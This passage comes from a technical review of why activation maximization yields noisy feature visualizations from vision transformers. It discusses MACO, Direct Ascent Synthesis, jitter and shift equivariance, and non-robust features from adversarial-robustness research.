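4. Run the crop through the network and compute the gradient of the target unit's response with respect to φ.
5. Update φ with NAdam, a variant of Adam, and return to step 2, for 256 steps in all.

MACO has no boost or penalty weight λ to tune, and its optimizer has half as many variables. Fine waves can't build up, even under a steady gradient, because their strength is fixed. If the excess energy were the main problem with the images, MACO should repair most of the damage.

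MACO, which fixes the magnitudes of the Fourier spectrum, partly repairs the images. Six other classifiers recognized between 48% and 84% of the MACO pictures made from a ViT, compared with between 25% and 62% of the Fourier pictures. But the Fourier pictures in that test came from a different set of transformations, so the fixed spectrum may not explain the whole difference. Görgün and colleagues came closer to isolating its effect, since their Fourier baseline used the same crops and noise as MACO. Fixing the magnitudes raised CLIP's recognition rate on all five networks but left it far below the rate for photographs. The FID scores in their main comparison improved on ResNet50 and ViT-L-16 and got worse on ConvNeXt, DenseNet121 and ViT-L-32. In Fel and colleagues' own ablation on FlexiViT, with all random transformations removed, the FID was 325 for MACO and 313 for Fourier parameterization,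 so the constraint alone did not improve that score either.

A natural spectrum only weakly constrains an image because it fixes how much detail there is at each scale, but not where that detail goes. Even exactly natural magnitudes give shapeless clouds when the phases are random. A photograph concentrates its fine detail at edges and in textures, but an optimizer that controls the phases can gather the same amount of detail into patches of noise. This would explain why Zhou and colleagues still found high-frequency artifacts in MACO images from DINOv3.

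The constraint also prevents MACO from showing an unusually strong fine texture at full strength, even when a unit really does respond to one.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis: several resolutions at once

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) produced much more natural pictures without fixing the spectrum. It used CLIP, which turns both images and captions into vectors of 512 numbers. Given a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", it searched for an image whose vector pointed in the same direction as the caption's.

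They built the image as a sum of components P_r, from a single colour value (1 × 1 pixel) up to full resolution (224 × 224):

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Here resize enlarges each component to full size, and tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. All the components change together at every step. Fort and Whitaker ran plain stochastic gradient descent for 100 steps. At each step they averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction and with noise added. They also averaged over three versions of CLIP, all ViTs with 32-pixel patches, but found that one was enough.

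The sum acts as another low-frequency boost. One pixel of P_r covers (224/r)² pixels of the image. Its gradient is the sum of theirs, and a step moves all of them together. A broad wave fits into nearly all the components and gets a push from each, while a wave with frequency f fits only into those with r of at least 2f. Its total push is therefore roughly proportional to

Σ (224/r)², summed over r from 2f to 224

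If every resolution contributes and the gradients are equal, the wave at f = 1 moves about 14 times as far as the wave at f = 10 and about 1,100 times as far as the wave at f = 100. The second ratio lies between the 100 to 1 of Adam and the 10,000 to 1 of plain gradient steps with w = 1/f. Fort and Whitaker also stopped after 100 steps, so over the whole run the wave at f = 100 moves less than a tenth as far as the wave at f = 1 moves in one step. Under the standard recipe, the wave at f = 100 can move about 26 times as far as the wave at f = 1 moves in one step.

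The finished image they analysed had a power spectrum close to 1/f², as photographs do. Power is the square of strength, so strength fell as about 1/f. The resemblance to photographs looks less surprising after the calculation above, because their method already favours a falling spectrum.

The full-resolution component of Fort and Whitaker's method can represent any image by itself, including the noisy ones that ordinary optimization finds. The method changes only the path the optimization takes, yet it produced recognizable scenes from ViTs. The gradients of these models must therefore contain enough broad structure to build on, as the standard recipe assumes. The result also supports a modest version of Fel and colleagues' suggestion that the usual boost is too weak for the length of the run.

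The comparison with feature visualization is limited, partly because matching a caption that describes a whole scene is a broader goal than exciting one neuron. Fort and Whitaker also added corrective prompts, penalizing similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" because CLIP otherwise tended to spell out the caption inside the picture. They present examples instead of scores. In the one example where they removed parts of the method, optimizing pixels directly gave noise, while shifts and averaging over models gave some structure. Only the full method gave a coherent picture. They found that neither the shifts and noise nor the multiple resolutions were enough alone, and they say they lack a complete theory of why the combination works.

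Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models gave particularly bad images for no obvious reason. They constructed the images the same way for each model, so something in those models, and not only the method, must affect the result.

### Noise as a symptom

It is accurate to say that a noisy picture has an excess of high frequencies, but this means much the same as calling it noisy. To explain the failure, we also need to know why the gradient pushes the image toward fine detail more persistently in some models than in others. Downsampling is the best-documented source of high frequencies in the gradient, but the older networks that gave good pictures also downsample, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself.

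The account also doesn't explain repeated motifs, one of the main failures. Görgün and colleagues found them in MACO images from ResNet50 and ViT-L-32, even though MACO gives every image a natural frequency spectrum. Fel and colleagues had also noticed repeated patterns, and added a transparency map that fades out areas where the gradient was weak during optimization. There is no mathematical reason to expect a fixed spectrum to prevent repetition, because moving a motif changes the phases of its waves but not their magnitudes. MACO does prevent perfectly regular tiling, which would concentrate the energy in a few waves, but irregularly scattered copies have on average the same mix of frequencies as a single motif.

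It also matters whether the noise affects the target unit's response. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, the texture that appeared with colour barely changed the predicted response. One could run the same check on a noisy ViT image by blurring it and measuring the response again. If the response hardly falls, the noise is a by-product of the search, and a better boost or a shorter run should remove it with little loss. If the response falls sharply, the fine detail was driving the unit, and smoothing it away would hide part of what the unit detects.

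## Does jitter stop working when a model is not translation equivariant?

Jitter is meant to weaken fine patterns that excite the target unit only at one exact alignment, but Fel and colleagues found that random transformations were not enough on modern architectures.

One possible reason activation maximization fails on ViTs is that jitter depends on translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the network's internal responses by the same amount and changes nothing else, or f(tx) = t f(x) for a shift t. Convolutional layers are designed to come close to this. A shifted frog excites the same channel at a shifted position, so successive steps keep improving the same frog. A ViT divides the image along a fixed grid and adds a position embedding to every patch. If each shift therefore amounts to a different input, the steps may pull the image in conflicting directions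 and never produce a clear picture.

### What a shift changes inside a network

*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim et al., 2023) explains the effect of the fixed grid. Suppose each patch is 16 by 16 pixels. When the image moves sideways by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so every patch token changes. When it moves by exactly 16 pixels, the same patches reappear one position over in the grid. An image can therefore be divided into patches in 16 different ways along each axis, or 256 in all.

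Position embeddings cause a second difference, which remains even when the image moves by a whole patch. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia et al., 2023) points out that the model adds a fixed vector to each position in the patch grid, so a patch that moves gets a different vector.

Ding and colleagues count the feed-forward and normalization layers as equivariant, while Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, list both among the layers that need repair. The two papers consider different kinds of shift. Both layers process every token the same way, so shifting the tokens by whole positions shifts the output by the same amount. But a one-pixel shift is a sixteenth of a patch, and these layers introduce small errors of their own under fractional shifts.

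Convolutional networks aren't fully translation equivariant either, because a layer with a stride above 1 also samples its input on a grid. In this respect a ViT differs from AlexNet mainly in degree, since the ViT's patch embedding has a stride of 16 pixels and AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4.

### What jitter averages

Let L(x) be the response of the target unit and g(x) its gradient with respect to the pixels. To keep the algebra exact, let pixels that leave the image at one edge return at the opposite edge. With jitter, the optimizer maximizes the average of L(tx) over random shifts t, and the gradient of this average is

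ḡ(x) = E_t [ t⁻¹ g(tx) ]

For each shift, the program moves the image, computes the gradient, and moves the gradient back into line with the original image.

Now suppose L is fully shift-invariant, so that L(tx) = L(x) for every image and every shift. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives t⁻¹ g(tx) = g(x). Every term in the average then equals g(x), so ḡ(x) = g(x), and jitter leaves the gradient and any noise in it unchanged. This would happen for a class logit, or for a channel summed over all positions, in a perfectly equivariant network, even though equivariance was supposed to make jitter work.

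A single neuron is different because its response depends on where the feature is. Let a_p(x) be the response of a channel at position p. In an equivariant network a_p(tx) = a_{p−t}(x), so jitter maximizes

E_t [ a_{p−t}(x) ]

This is the average of the channel over positions near p. Jitter acts as pooling here, so it favours images that excite the channel throughout a small neighbourhood instead of at one point.

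Real networks are only partly equivariant. As a simple model, write the gradient as m(x) + c, where m(x) moves with the image and c is a pattern that stays fixed to the network's grid. Moving the gradient back leaves m(x) as it was but displaces c, so

ḡ(x) = m(x) + E_t [ t⁻¹ c ]

Jitter keeps the part of the gradient that shifts with the image and blurs the part that stays fixed to the pixel grid, c. The checkerboards that strided convolutions leave in the gradient belong to c, which may be why jitter helped on older networks. Jitter therefore has something to remove only when the model is not fully equivariant.

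A weaker form of the hypothesis could still hold. The gradient may also have a part r_t that changes erratically from one shift to the next. Over N plain gradient steps, the total from the shared part m grows in proportion to N, but the total from r_t grows only as √N because its contributions point in random directions. In a run of 2,560 steps, √N is about 51, so even if r_t were ten times as long as m at every step, the total from m would be about five times as long as the total from r_t. This calculation ignores how the gradient changes as the image develops, but it suggests that conflicting steps would slow the search and leave some noise, and would prevent a picture from forming only if the gradients at different shifts had almost nothing in common.

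### A pattern locked to the patch grid

How far must jitter reach to remove c? Take a wave in the gradient that repeats every 16 pixels, in step with the patches of a ViT-B/16. If jitter draws every whole-pixel offset from −k to k equally often, the fraction of the wave that survives is

(1/(2k+1)) Σ cos(2πj/16) = sin((2k+1)π/16) / ((2k+1) sin(π/16))

where j runs from −k to k. For jitter of plus or minus 4 pixels there are nine offsets, and the fraction is 0.981 / (9 × 0.195), or about 56%. If jitter instead draws all 16 possible offsets equally often, the wave cancels completely. So does any finer pattern that repeats from patch to patch, and only the average colour of the pattern remains.

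Short jitter removes fine detail better than coarse detail. The same nine offsets leave 11% of a wave that repeats every 8 pixels and 11% of a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel in one direction, but 88% of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, the patch width of ViT-L-32. A few pixels of jitter can therefore remove most of the checkerboard pattern of a convolutional network while leaving most of the patch pattern of a ViT.

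That would be a fault of the settings, and easy to correct. The reference recipe for GoogLeNet includes a shift of up to 16 pixels. If this means 16 pixels in either direction, the shift leaves only 1/33 of the wave, or 3%. Görgün and colleagues used random crops for their Fourier and MACO pictures. These crops move across many patches and also change the scale, yet the pictures from their ViTs were still poor, so a pattern fixed to the grid is unlikely to explain those failures.

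### Averaging the gradient of a ViT

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) uses nearly the same average to produce attribution maps. It first splits a ViT's gradient into two parts.

Each layer of a ViT, apart from a constant, multiplies its input X by a matrix or a set of weights that itself depends on X. In attention, for instance, the layer computes the attention weights from the tokens and then uses them to mix the same tokens. By the product rule, the derivative of such a layer F is

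DF = L(X) + (DL(X)) X

Here L(X) is the layer's input-dependent operation, not the response of a unit. The first term, which Wróbel and colleagues call the effective transformation, describes what the layer does to its input with the attention weights held fixed. The second term, operator variation, describes how the weights would change if the input changed slightly. DAVE discards this second term because it can amplify unstable, high-frequency detail.

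The remaining term still contained grid-like artifacts, which Wróbel and colleagues attribute to the patch embedding and to attention. The artifacts changed little between photographs, as would be expected of the fixed pattern c. To suppress them, DAVE randomly alters the photograph, computes the effective transformation, reverses the alteration and averages over 50 samples. The alterations are horizontal flips, rotations of up to 20 degrees and wrapped shifts of up to a tenth of the image, along with added noise. In a 224-pixel image the shifts reach about 22 pixels, more than one patch. By the formula above, the shifts alone would leave about 6% of the 16-pixel wave, plus a random remainder because the sample is small.

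In Wróbel and colleagues' example images, the averaging removes most of the grid and leaves detail that follows the object. Maps from SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, still show the patch grid clearly. The formula predicts this, since adding noise doesn't move the image relative to the grid.

They also tested the complete DAVE method on composites of four photographs from different classes, measuring how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right photograph. A map with no information would score 25%. DAVE scored between 60% and 66% on three supervised ViTs, compared with 30% to 34% for SmoothGrad and between 54% and 58% for the best competing method on each model. These scores are for the whole method, so they don't isolate the contribution of the shifts.

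The result counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. If each shift of a photograph were an unrelated input to a ViT, averaging would have left little, but it left a detailed outline of the object. The result doesn't settle whether the hypothesis holds for activation maximization, which starts from noise and follows the full gradient, including the operator variation that DAVE discards. If this term is large and changes erratically with the shift, it would act as r_t. Running activation maximization with the effective transformation in place of the gradient would test this. The response might not rise at every step, because the effective transformation isn't the true gradient, but cleaner pictures would suggest that operator variation is a source of the noise.

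### How sensitive are the models to shifts?

The hypothesis also requires ViTs to be much less equivariant than the convolutional networks that gave good pictures. The largest set of measurements doesn't support this. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi et al., 2022) tested 410 image classifiers by computing how fast each model's output changes as the image starts to move, squaring this rate, and averaging it over images, so a perfectly invariant classifier would score zero. Among models of equal accuracy, it found no significant difference between convolutional networks and ViTs. Two other measures, with shifts of up to 10 pixels, gave similar trends.

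In ViTs the patch embedding was the largest source of error, while in convolutional networks much of the error came from downsampling and the nonlinear functions. Training evidently makes up for much of the translation equivariance that the architecture lacks.

Michaeli and Soudry nevertheless describe ViTs as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks, citing earlier work. In their own experiments, they compare how often different versions of XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, predict the same label after a random wrapped shift. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues tested four other transformers similarly, comparing the labels predicted under two different shifts. Both groups also built versions designed to be equivariant.

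| Network | Label unchanged, standard version | Label unchanged, equivariant version |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 83.7% | 99.2% |
| XCiT-Small | 91.4% | 99.5% |
| Swin-T | 86.7% | 99.98% |
| SwinV2-T | 87.7% | 99.98% |
| CvT-13 | 86.9% | 100% |
| MViTv2-T | 90.0% | 100% |

Wrapped shifts can cut an object in two at the edge of the image. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues used ordinary shifts, the standard versions predicted the same label in 92% to 94% of cases, and the equivariant versions improved on this by less than one percentage point. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) reports that shifts of up to 16 pixels reduced accuracy only slightly for both ViTs and convolutional networks.

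Random shifts may understate the problem, because an optimizer searches for weak points. Michaeli and Soudry also measured accuracy by counting a photograph as correct only if the model classified it correctly at every shift they tried. By this standard, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for XCiT-Nano and from 82.0% to 70.9% for XCiT-Small. Some alignments evidently matter a great deal, which is a reason to use jitter on transformers.

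Convolutional networks also have weak alignments. In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) pasted 200 cut-out objects at every possible position on a white background and compared the resulting features. In AlexNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the similarity rose and fell in a grid pattern, which almost disappeared when the networks blurred their activations before downsampling. The final features also contained the object's position. A linear classifier using ResNet-50's final features could tell with 99% accuracy whether a large object was in the left or right half of the image.

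All these tests used recognizable images, and a label can stay the same while the gradient changes a lot. Gruver and colleagues found that models became less equivariant on medical images, which look unlike their training data. Optimized images are probably even less like the training data. But equivariance dropped about as much in convolutional networks as in ViTs, so this result gives no reason to expect jitter to fail only on ViTs.

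Gruver and colleagues also found that larger models tend to be more equivariant. Combined with the formula for ḡ, this suggests the opposite explanation, that jitter loses its effect on large models because they are too tolerant of shifts. A fine pattern that keeps its effect wherever it moves belongs to m(x), and no amount of jitter will remove it. This would also apply to large convolutional networks, but only if the models are as tolerant of shifts in noise as they are of shifts in photographs, which they did not measure.

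Position embeddings may cause more trouble in models trained without labels. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear models to predict a patch's position from its final features, using microscope images with no preferred direction. For DINOv2, the predictions consistently explained 80% or more of the variation in position. The values of some channels rose from one side of the image to the other, or from the centre outwards, whatever the image showed. Activation maximization would reveal little about such a channel. Supervised ViTs showed much less of this bias and had no such channels, so position embeddings are a weaker explanation for the poor pictures from ImageNet classifiers.

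### Pictures made with jitter

Several groups, including Ghiasi and colleagues and Fort and Whitaker, have used jitter on ViTs with some success. A personal research page, *Transformer and Mixer Features*, shows patterned images from ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16, made with jitter and a blur after each step. When the target was a neuron in a single patch, the pattern appeared mainly in that patch's part of the image. The neuron seems to act much like one at a single position in a convolutional network, even though attention would let it draw on the whole image. The page has no measurements and no runs without jitter, so it can't show how much jitter contributed.

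The hypothesis also wrongly predicts the effect of patch size. An image can be divided into 32-pixel patches in 1,024 ways, compared with 256 for 16-pixel patches, so the steps should conflict more with the larger patches. But CLIP recognized far more of the pictures from ViT-L-32 than from ViT-L-16. Large convolutional networks failed in the same comparison, even though they have neither a 16-pixel patch grid nor position embeddings.

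### A test on matched models

To settle the question, one would run the same activation maximization procedure on models that differ only in position encoding or patch stride. One suitable pair is Swin-T and Rojas-Gomez and colleagues' equivariant version of it, which has the same number of parameters. For each image, the equivariant version tests every alignment of the patch grid and uses the one whose tokens have the most energy, so the grid moves with the image. It makes similar choices later in the network.

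One would generate pictures for the class logits of both versions, with and without wrapped jitter. Jitter should make almost no difference for the equivariant version, because these shifts hardly change its logits. If the equivariant version gave clear pictures and the standard version gave noisy ones, the fixed grid would be the cause of the noise. If both gave equally noisy pictures, missing equivariance could not be the main cause, at least for Swin. That result might not apply to a plain ViT, because Swin limits much of its attention to small windows.

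Pawlowsky and colleagues removed the position embeddings from a small DINOv2 and retrained two versions with the same settings. One has no position encoding, and the other uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two patches in proportion to their distance, so that only relative position matters. Testing jitter on these models would isolate the effect of position encoding, but the experiments with them, like those with the equivariant Swin, examine features, segmentations and predicted labels, not optimized images.

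The closest evidence on patch stride again comes from attribution. Wróbel and colleagues compared two B-cos ViTs, which are built so that their own weights serve as an explanation. Only one began with a stack of ordinary convolutions. The attribution maps were noisier without the convolutions, which suggests that the patch embedding contributes to the noise.

A cheaper measurement needs no new training. For any image x, compute the returned gradient v_t = t⁻¹ g(tx) at many shifts, and then

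A = ‖E_t v_t‖² / E_t ‖v_t‖²

A is 1 when the gradients at all shifts agree, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Shifts by whole patches would show the effect of the position embeddings alone, while shifts of 0 to 15 pixels would mainly show the effect of the patch grid. Measuring A throughout a run on VGG and on a ViT would show whether the steps conflict more in the ViT. If A is similar in both but only the ViT's picture fills with noise, the noise must come from patterns that keep their effect when shifted.

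## Do the images show real features that people cannot read?

A pattern can have the same effect on a unit wherever it appears in an image and still be meaningless to people. If networks use such patterns to classify photographs, activation maximization may be working correctly on ViTs, and the noise it produces may accurately show what the unit detects.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image datasets are full of such patterns, which they called non-robust features. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

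E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a change to the image too small to see can reverse what the feature indicates. Ordinary training rewards only correlation with the label, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint pattern that predicts "dog" equally well.

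### Learning from wrong labels

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph and picked a target class for it at random.
2. They altered the photograph very slightly, so that a standard network assigned it to the target class.
3. They labelled the altered photograph with the target class, so an obvious dog might carry the label "cat".
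4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6%.

The alteration might have added a trace of the target class's visible features. Gabriel Goh, whose reply Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that a network could gain a little accuracy from such traces. But in a second version of the experiment, the target depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then do worse than guessing. Networks trained on these images still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on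 Restricted ImageNet, where guessing gives about 10% and 11%.

Another of their experiments is closer to feature visualization. For each photograph, they took an unrelated one and optimized it until a standard network's activations in the layer before the logits matched those of the first photograph. The optimized images tended to look like their starting photographs. They then trained a network on these images, giving each the label of the photograph it had been matched to. This network classified real photographs well, though it had almost no resistance to adversarial changes. An optimized image can therefore contain real information about a class that people can't see.

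Ilyas and colleagues conclude that image priors hide features the network uses, and that explanations can't be both readable and faithful unless the training changes too. This follows if the noise in feature visualizations consists of non-robust features. Their experiments don't establish that, because they made tiny changes to photographs, while activation maximization makes large changes to random noise.

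Some adversarial changes also carry no useful information. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool only one network and from which a new network learns nothing, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Noise in an optimized picture could be either a feature or a bug. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

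*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of recognizable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an optimized picture that looks meaningless could be made up of many such parts, each too small for a person to identify.

### Why the optimizer would favour faint patterns

In a simple model from Ilyas and colleagues, a useful but faint pattern can come to dominate an image. Two classes have average images μ and −μ, and images in both classes vary around the average with covariance Σ. For an image x, the best classifier computes the response xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, up to a constant factor. Its gradient is Σ⁻¹μ, so activation maximization moves the image in that direction rather than towards the average image μ.

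Suppose an image consists of just two numbers. The first measures a broad shape, with averages of 1 and −1 in the two classes and a variance of 1. The second measures a faint texture, with averages of 0.1 and −0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. The texture is the more reliable clue, because its average is two standard deviations from zero and the shape's is only one. The gradient is

Σ⁻¹μ = (1/1, 0.1/0.0025) = (1, 40)

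The optimizer therefore adds 40 units of texture for every unit of shape, although members of the class contain ten times as much shape as texture. The picture would correctly show which clue affects the response most, but it would look nothing like a member of the class.

Adversarial training reduces this imbalance. At each step, the training program finds the small change to the image that most increases the network's error, and then trains the network on the changed image. In the two-class model, this has the effect of replacing Σ with

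Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + ((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)^½

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the permitted change gets larger. With 1/λ = 0.1, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.117, and the gradient becomes (0.84, 0.85). The texture no longer drowns out the shape.

### Pictures from adversarially trained networks

Real networks behave much as this model predicts. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained one ResNet-50 normally and another adversarially. They then maximized units in the layer before the logits by gradient ascent with no image prior. In the standard network, the optimizer easily found images that strongly activated the units, but these images tended to look meaningless and often resembled the starting image. In the adversarially trained network, recognizable patterns appeared. A given unit produced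 the same concept from different starting images, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

Santurkar and colleagues did the same with class scores in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They used gradient ascent on one robust classifier to generate new images and fill in missing parts of existing ones. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reported recognizable patterns even with a low-compute form of adversarial training, which uses one gradient step to find each harmful change.

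The robust ResNet-50 has the same strides and pooling as the standard one, so downsampling alone can't make the pictures noisy. Jitter and the low-frequency boost aren't always necessary, either. But the comparison doesn't show whether the standard network's noise consists of features or bugs, because adversarial training suppresses any strong response to a tiny change, whether or not that response helps to classify photographs. Robust networks usually do slightly worse on ordinary photographs, which is a hint that some of the suppressed responses were useful, but this might also happen simply because robustness is harder to learn.

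More recent work extends the comparison to large encoders. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from existing CLIP and DINO encoders, including ViTs and a ConvNeXt, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. One of their two methods needs no labels. If φ_orig(x) is the original encoder's output for a photograph, the new encoder φ learns to reduce

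max_δ ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where δ may change each pixel value by at most 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The encoder thus learns to give almost the same output as before even when someone has tampered with the photograph.

Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and optimized it so that the encoder's output for it matched the output for a photograph. This produced only adversarial noise with the standard CLIP encoder, but an image with the right content with the robust one. After comparing the encoders, they used ConvNeXt for most of their remaining CLIP experiments, so these pictures are probably better evidence about large convolutional networks than about ViTs.

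The evidence for ViTs is indirect. In one test, people had chosen which of two images looked more like a third, and Croce and colleagues checked how often each encoder made the same choice. Fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/16 for robustness raised its agreement with people from 85.1% to 90.6%. When the images were altered to mislead the encoder, the standard version agreed with people 0.0% of the time and the robust version 71.5%. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training shifts the encoder towards robust features, which are closer to what people see. Fine-tuning leaves the ViT's patch grid and attention in place, so running standard activation maximization on both versions would show whether those parts of the design cause noise by themselves.

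*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this account. The researchers fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 corrupted photographs at a time. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last block and compared the active features for each photograph with those for its blurred copy. The two sets were about as similar in the fine-tuned model as in the original, which suggests that fine-tuning had not fundamentally changed what the model represents.

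But their "adversarial" images contained ordinary Gaussian blur or random noise rather than changes chosen to mislead the network. For a response that is linear in the pixels, random noise typically has only 1/√d of the effect of the worst change of the same length, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is about 1/388. Training on random noise therefore does little to stop a network from relying on non-robust features. Accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but training on blur barely helped with noise, and vice versa. Gao and colleagues did not optimize any images, so their study provides little evidence on whether standard adversarial training would give clear pictures from ViTs.

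### Can other networks read the pictures?

If a picture contains real features of a class, other networks trained on the same classes should recognize it, because they have probably learned similar features. They should not recognize a picture that only exploits a bug in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this when they trained five architectures on adversarial examples made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

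Fel and colleagues ran the corresponding test on feature visualizations. They showed their 500 pictures per model to six other ImageNet classifiers, all convolutional, and counted how often each chose the target class. Each cell gives the rate for Fourier pictures, then the rate for MACO pictures.

| Classifier | Pictures from FlexiViT | Pictures from ViT | Pictures from ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
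| MobileNet | 38% / 68% | 37% / 48% | 36% / 93% |
| VGG16 | 30% / 64% | 30% / 50% | 20% / 90% |
| Xception | 61% / 85% | 62% / 73% | 64% / 97% |
| EfficientNet | 25% / 88% | 25% / 63% | 21% / 82% |
| ConvNeXt | 52% / 96% | 55% / 84% | 60% / 93% |
| DenseNet | 32% / 84% | 31% / 66% | 25% / 93% |

The classifiers recognized between 20% and 64% of the Fourier pictures, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. On average, they recognized 40% of the ViT's Fourier pictures and 38% of ResNetV2's, even though the ViT isn't a convolutional network. Fourier pictures gave people no significant help in the online study. If networks with different designs can recognize pictures that people can't, shared non-robust features are a better explanation than a quirk of one network's weights.

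A more ordinary explanation may be that the pictures contain faint but legible clues, such as the orange of a monarch butterfly or the texture of fur, and that a classifier needs no more than these. The random transformations would also favour large, stable clues of this kind. Fel and colleagues did not ask people to name the classes of these pictures, so nobody knows how many of the pictures recognized by a classifier were illegible to people.

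The MACO scores are some evidence against the idea that the excess high frequencies carry the hidden features. MACO removes that excess, yet for every model, all six classifiers recognized more of the MACO pictures than of the other method's. If the excess contained many shared features, removing it should have made recognition harder. The extra noise seems to hinder other networks more than it helps them, although non-robust features could still be present at natural strength, and the two methods used different transformations.

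CLIP recognized far fewer Fourier pictures in the comparison by Görgün and colleagues. This could be because CLIP learned from captions and doesn't share the non-robust features of ImageNet classifiers. But the settings also differed, and most networks in that comparison failed to recognize most of their own Fourier pictures. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method succeeds, because a network should at least recognize a picture made of the features it really uses for a class.

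One could distinguish between the explanations by splitting each picture into coarse and fine detail and showing both parts to people and to other classifiers. If the classifiers recognize the fine part and people don't, shared non-robust features are the likely reason. If recognition depends on the coarse part, colour and texture are probably enough. One could also repeat the wrong-label experiment with activation maximization. This would mean starting from photographs of one class, maximizing the logit of another with the usual priors, and training a new network on the resulting images. Good accuracy on real photographs would show that the optimizer had added real features, whatever they looked like.

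### Vision transformers and fine detail

Ghiasi and colleagues tested how much classifiers depend on fine detail by removing high frequencies from ImageNet photographs. ResNets lost a lot of accuracy, and ViTs lost less. If a ViT hardly needs fine detail to recognize a dog, the fine noise in an image made by maximizing its dog output is unlikely to show how it recognizes dogs.

Yet fine detail can have little effect on a network's output for photographs and still have a strong effect in an optimized image. Suppose 10,000 fine waves each change a logit by an amount a, and in photographs the signs of these changes are unrelated to the class. The changes mostly cancel, so their total is typically about √10,000 · a = 100a. An optimizer can shift every wave so that all the changes are positive, which gives a total of 10,000a, a hundred times as much, without making any wave stronger. Filtering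 fine detail out of photographs would then reduce accuracy only slightly, because the detail only added random variation to the logit. In this case the noise is a blind spot rather than a non-robust feature, since it doesn't predict the class in real photographs.

The filtering result is also compatible with real non-robust features. A ViT might use both shape and fine texture, and still get the right answer from shape when the texture is gone. Accuracy wouldn't show this, but one could test for it by measuring how much the "dog" logit falls when the filter removes fine detail from photographs of dogs, and comparing that with the fall for other photographs. If it falls more for dogs, the ViT uses fine detail as evidence of a dog.

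Non-robust features don't have to be fine-grained either. The definition limits the size of the change that reverses them, not its frequency, so a broad but very faint gradation of colour would qualify. The filtering test can't detect such features, but they wouldn't explain why the pictures fill with fine noise.

### Why older networks gave readable pictures

Adversarial examples also fool AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, so these networks respond to patterns that people can't see. Yet standard activation maximization produced readable images from them, so responding to such patterns can't be enough to make the method fail.

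Activation maximization had limits even on the older networks where it succeeded. Engstrom and colleagues found that VGG16 was the best standard network to visualize, but even with jitter and rotations, its pictures were much less clear than those from a robust ResNet-50 with no prior. They also point out that Olah and colleagues got attractive pictures from GoogLeNet but found no particularly meaningful concepts in the neurons of the layer before its logits.

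The hypothesis could still hold if the image priors suppressed non-robust features in older networks but don't in newer ones, perhaps because larger models tolerate shifts better. Nobody appears to have measured this.

The presence of non-robust features in the data also doesn't explain why only some parts of a model give clear pictures. Ghiasi and colleagues got readable pictures from the feed-forward layers of a ViT but noise from its keys, queries and values, even though all these parts were trained on the same photographs with the same objective.

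## Do larger models pack more features into each unit?

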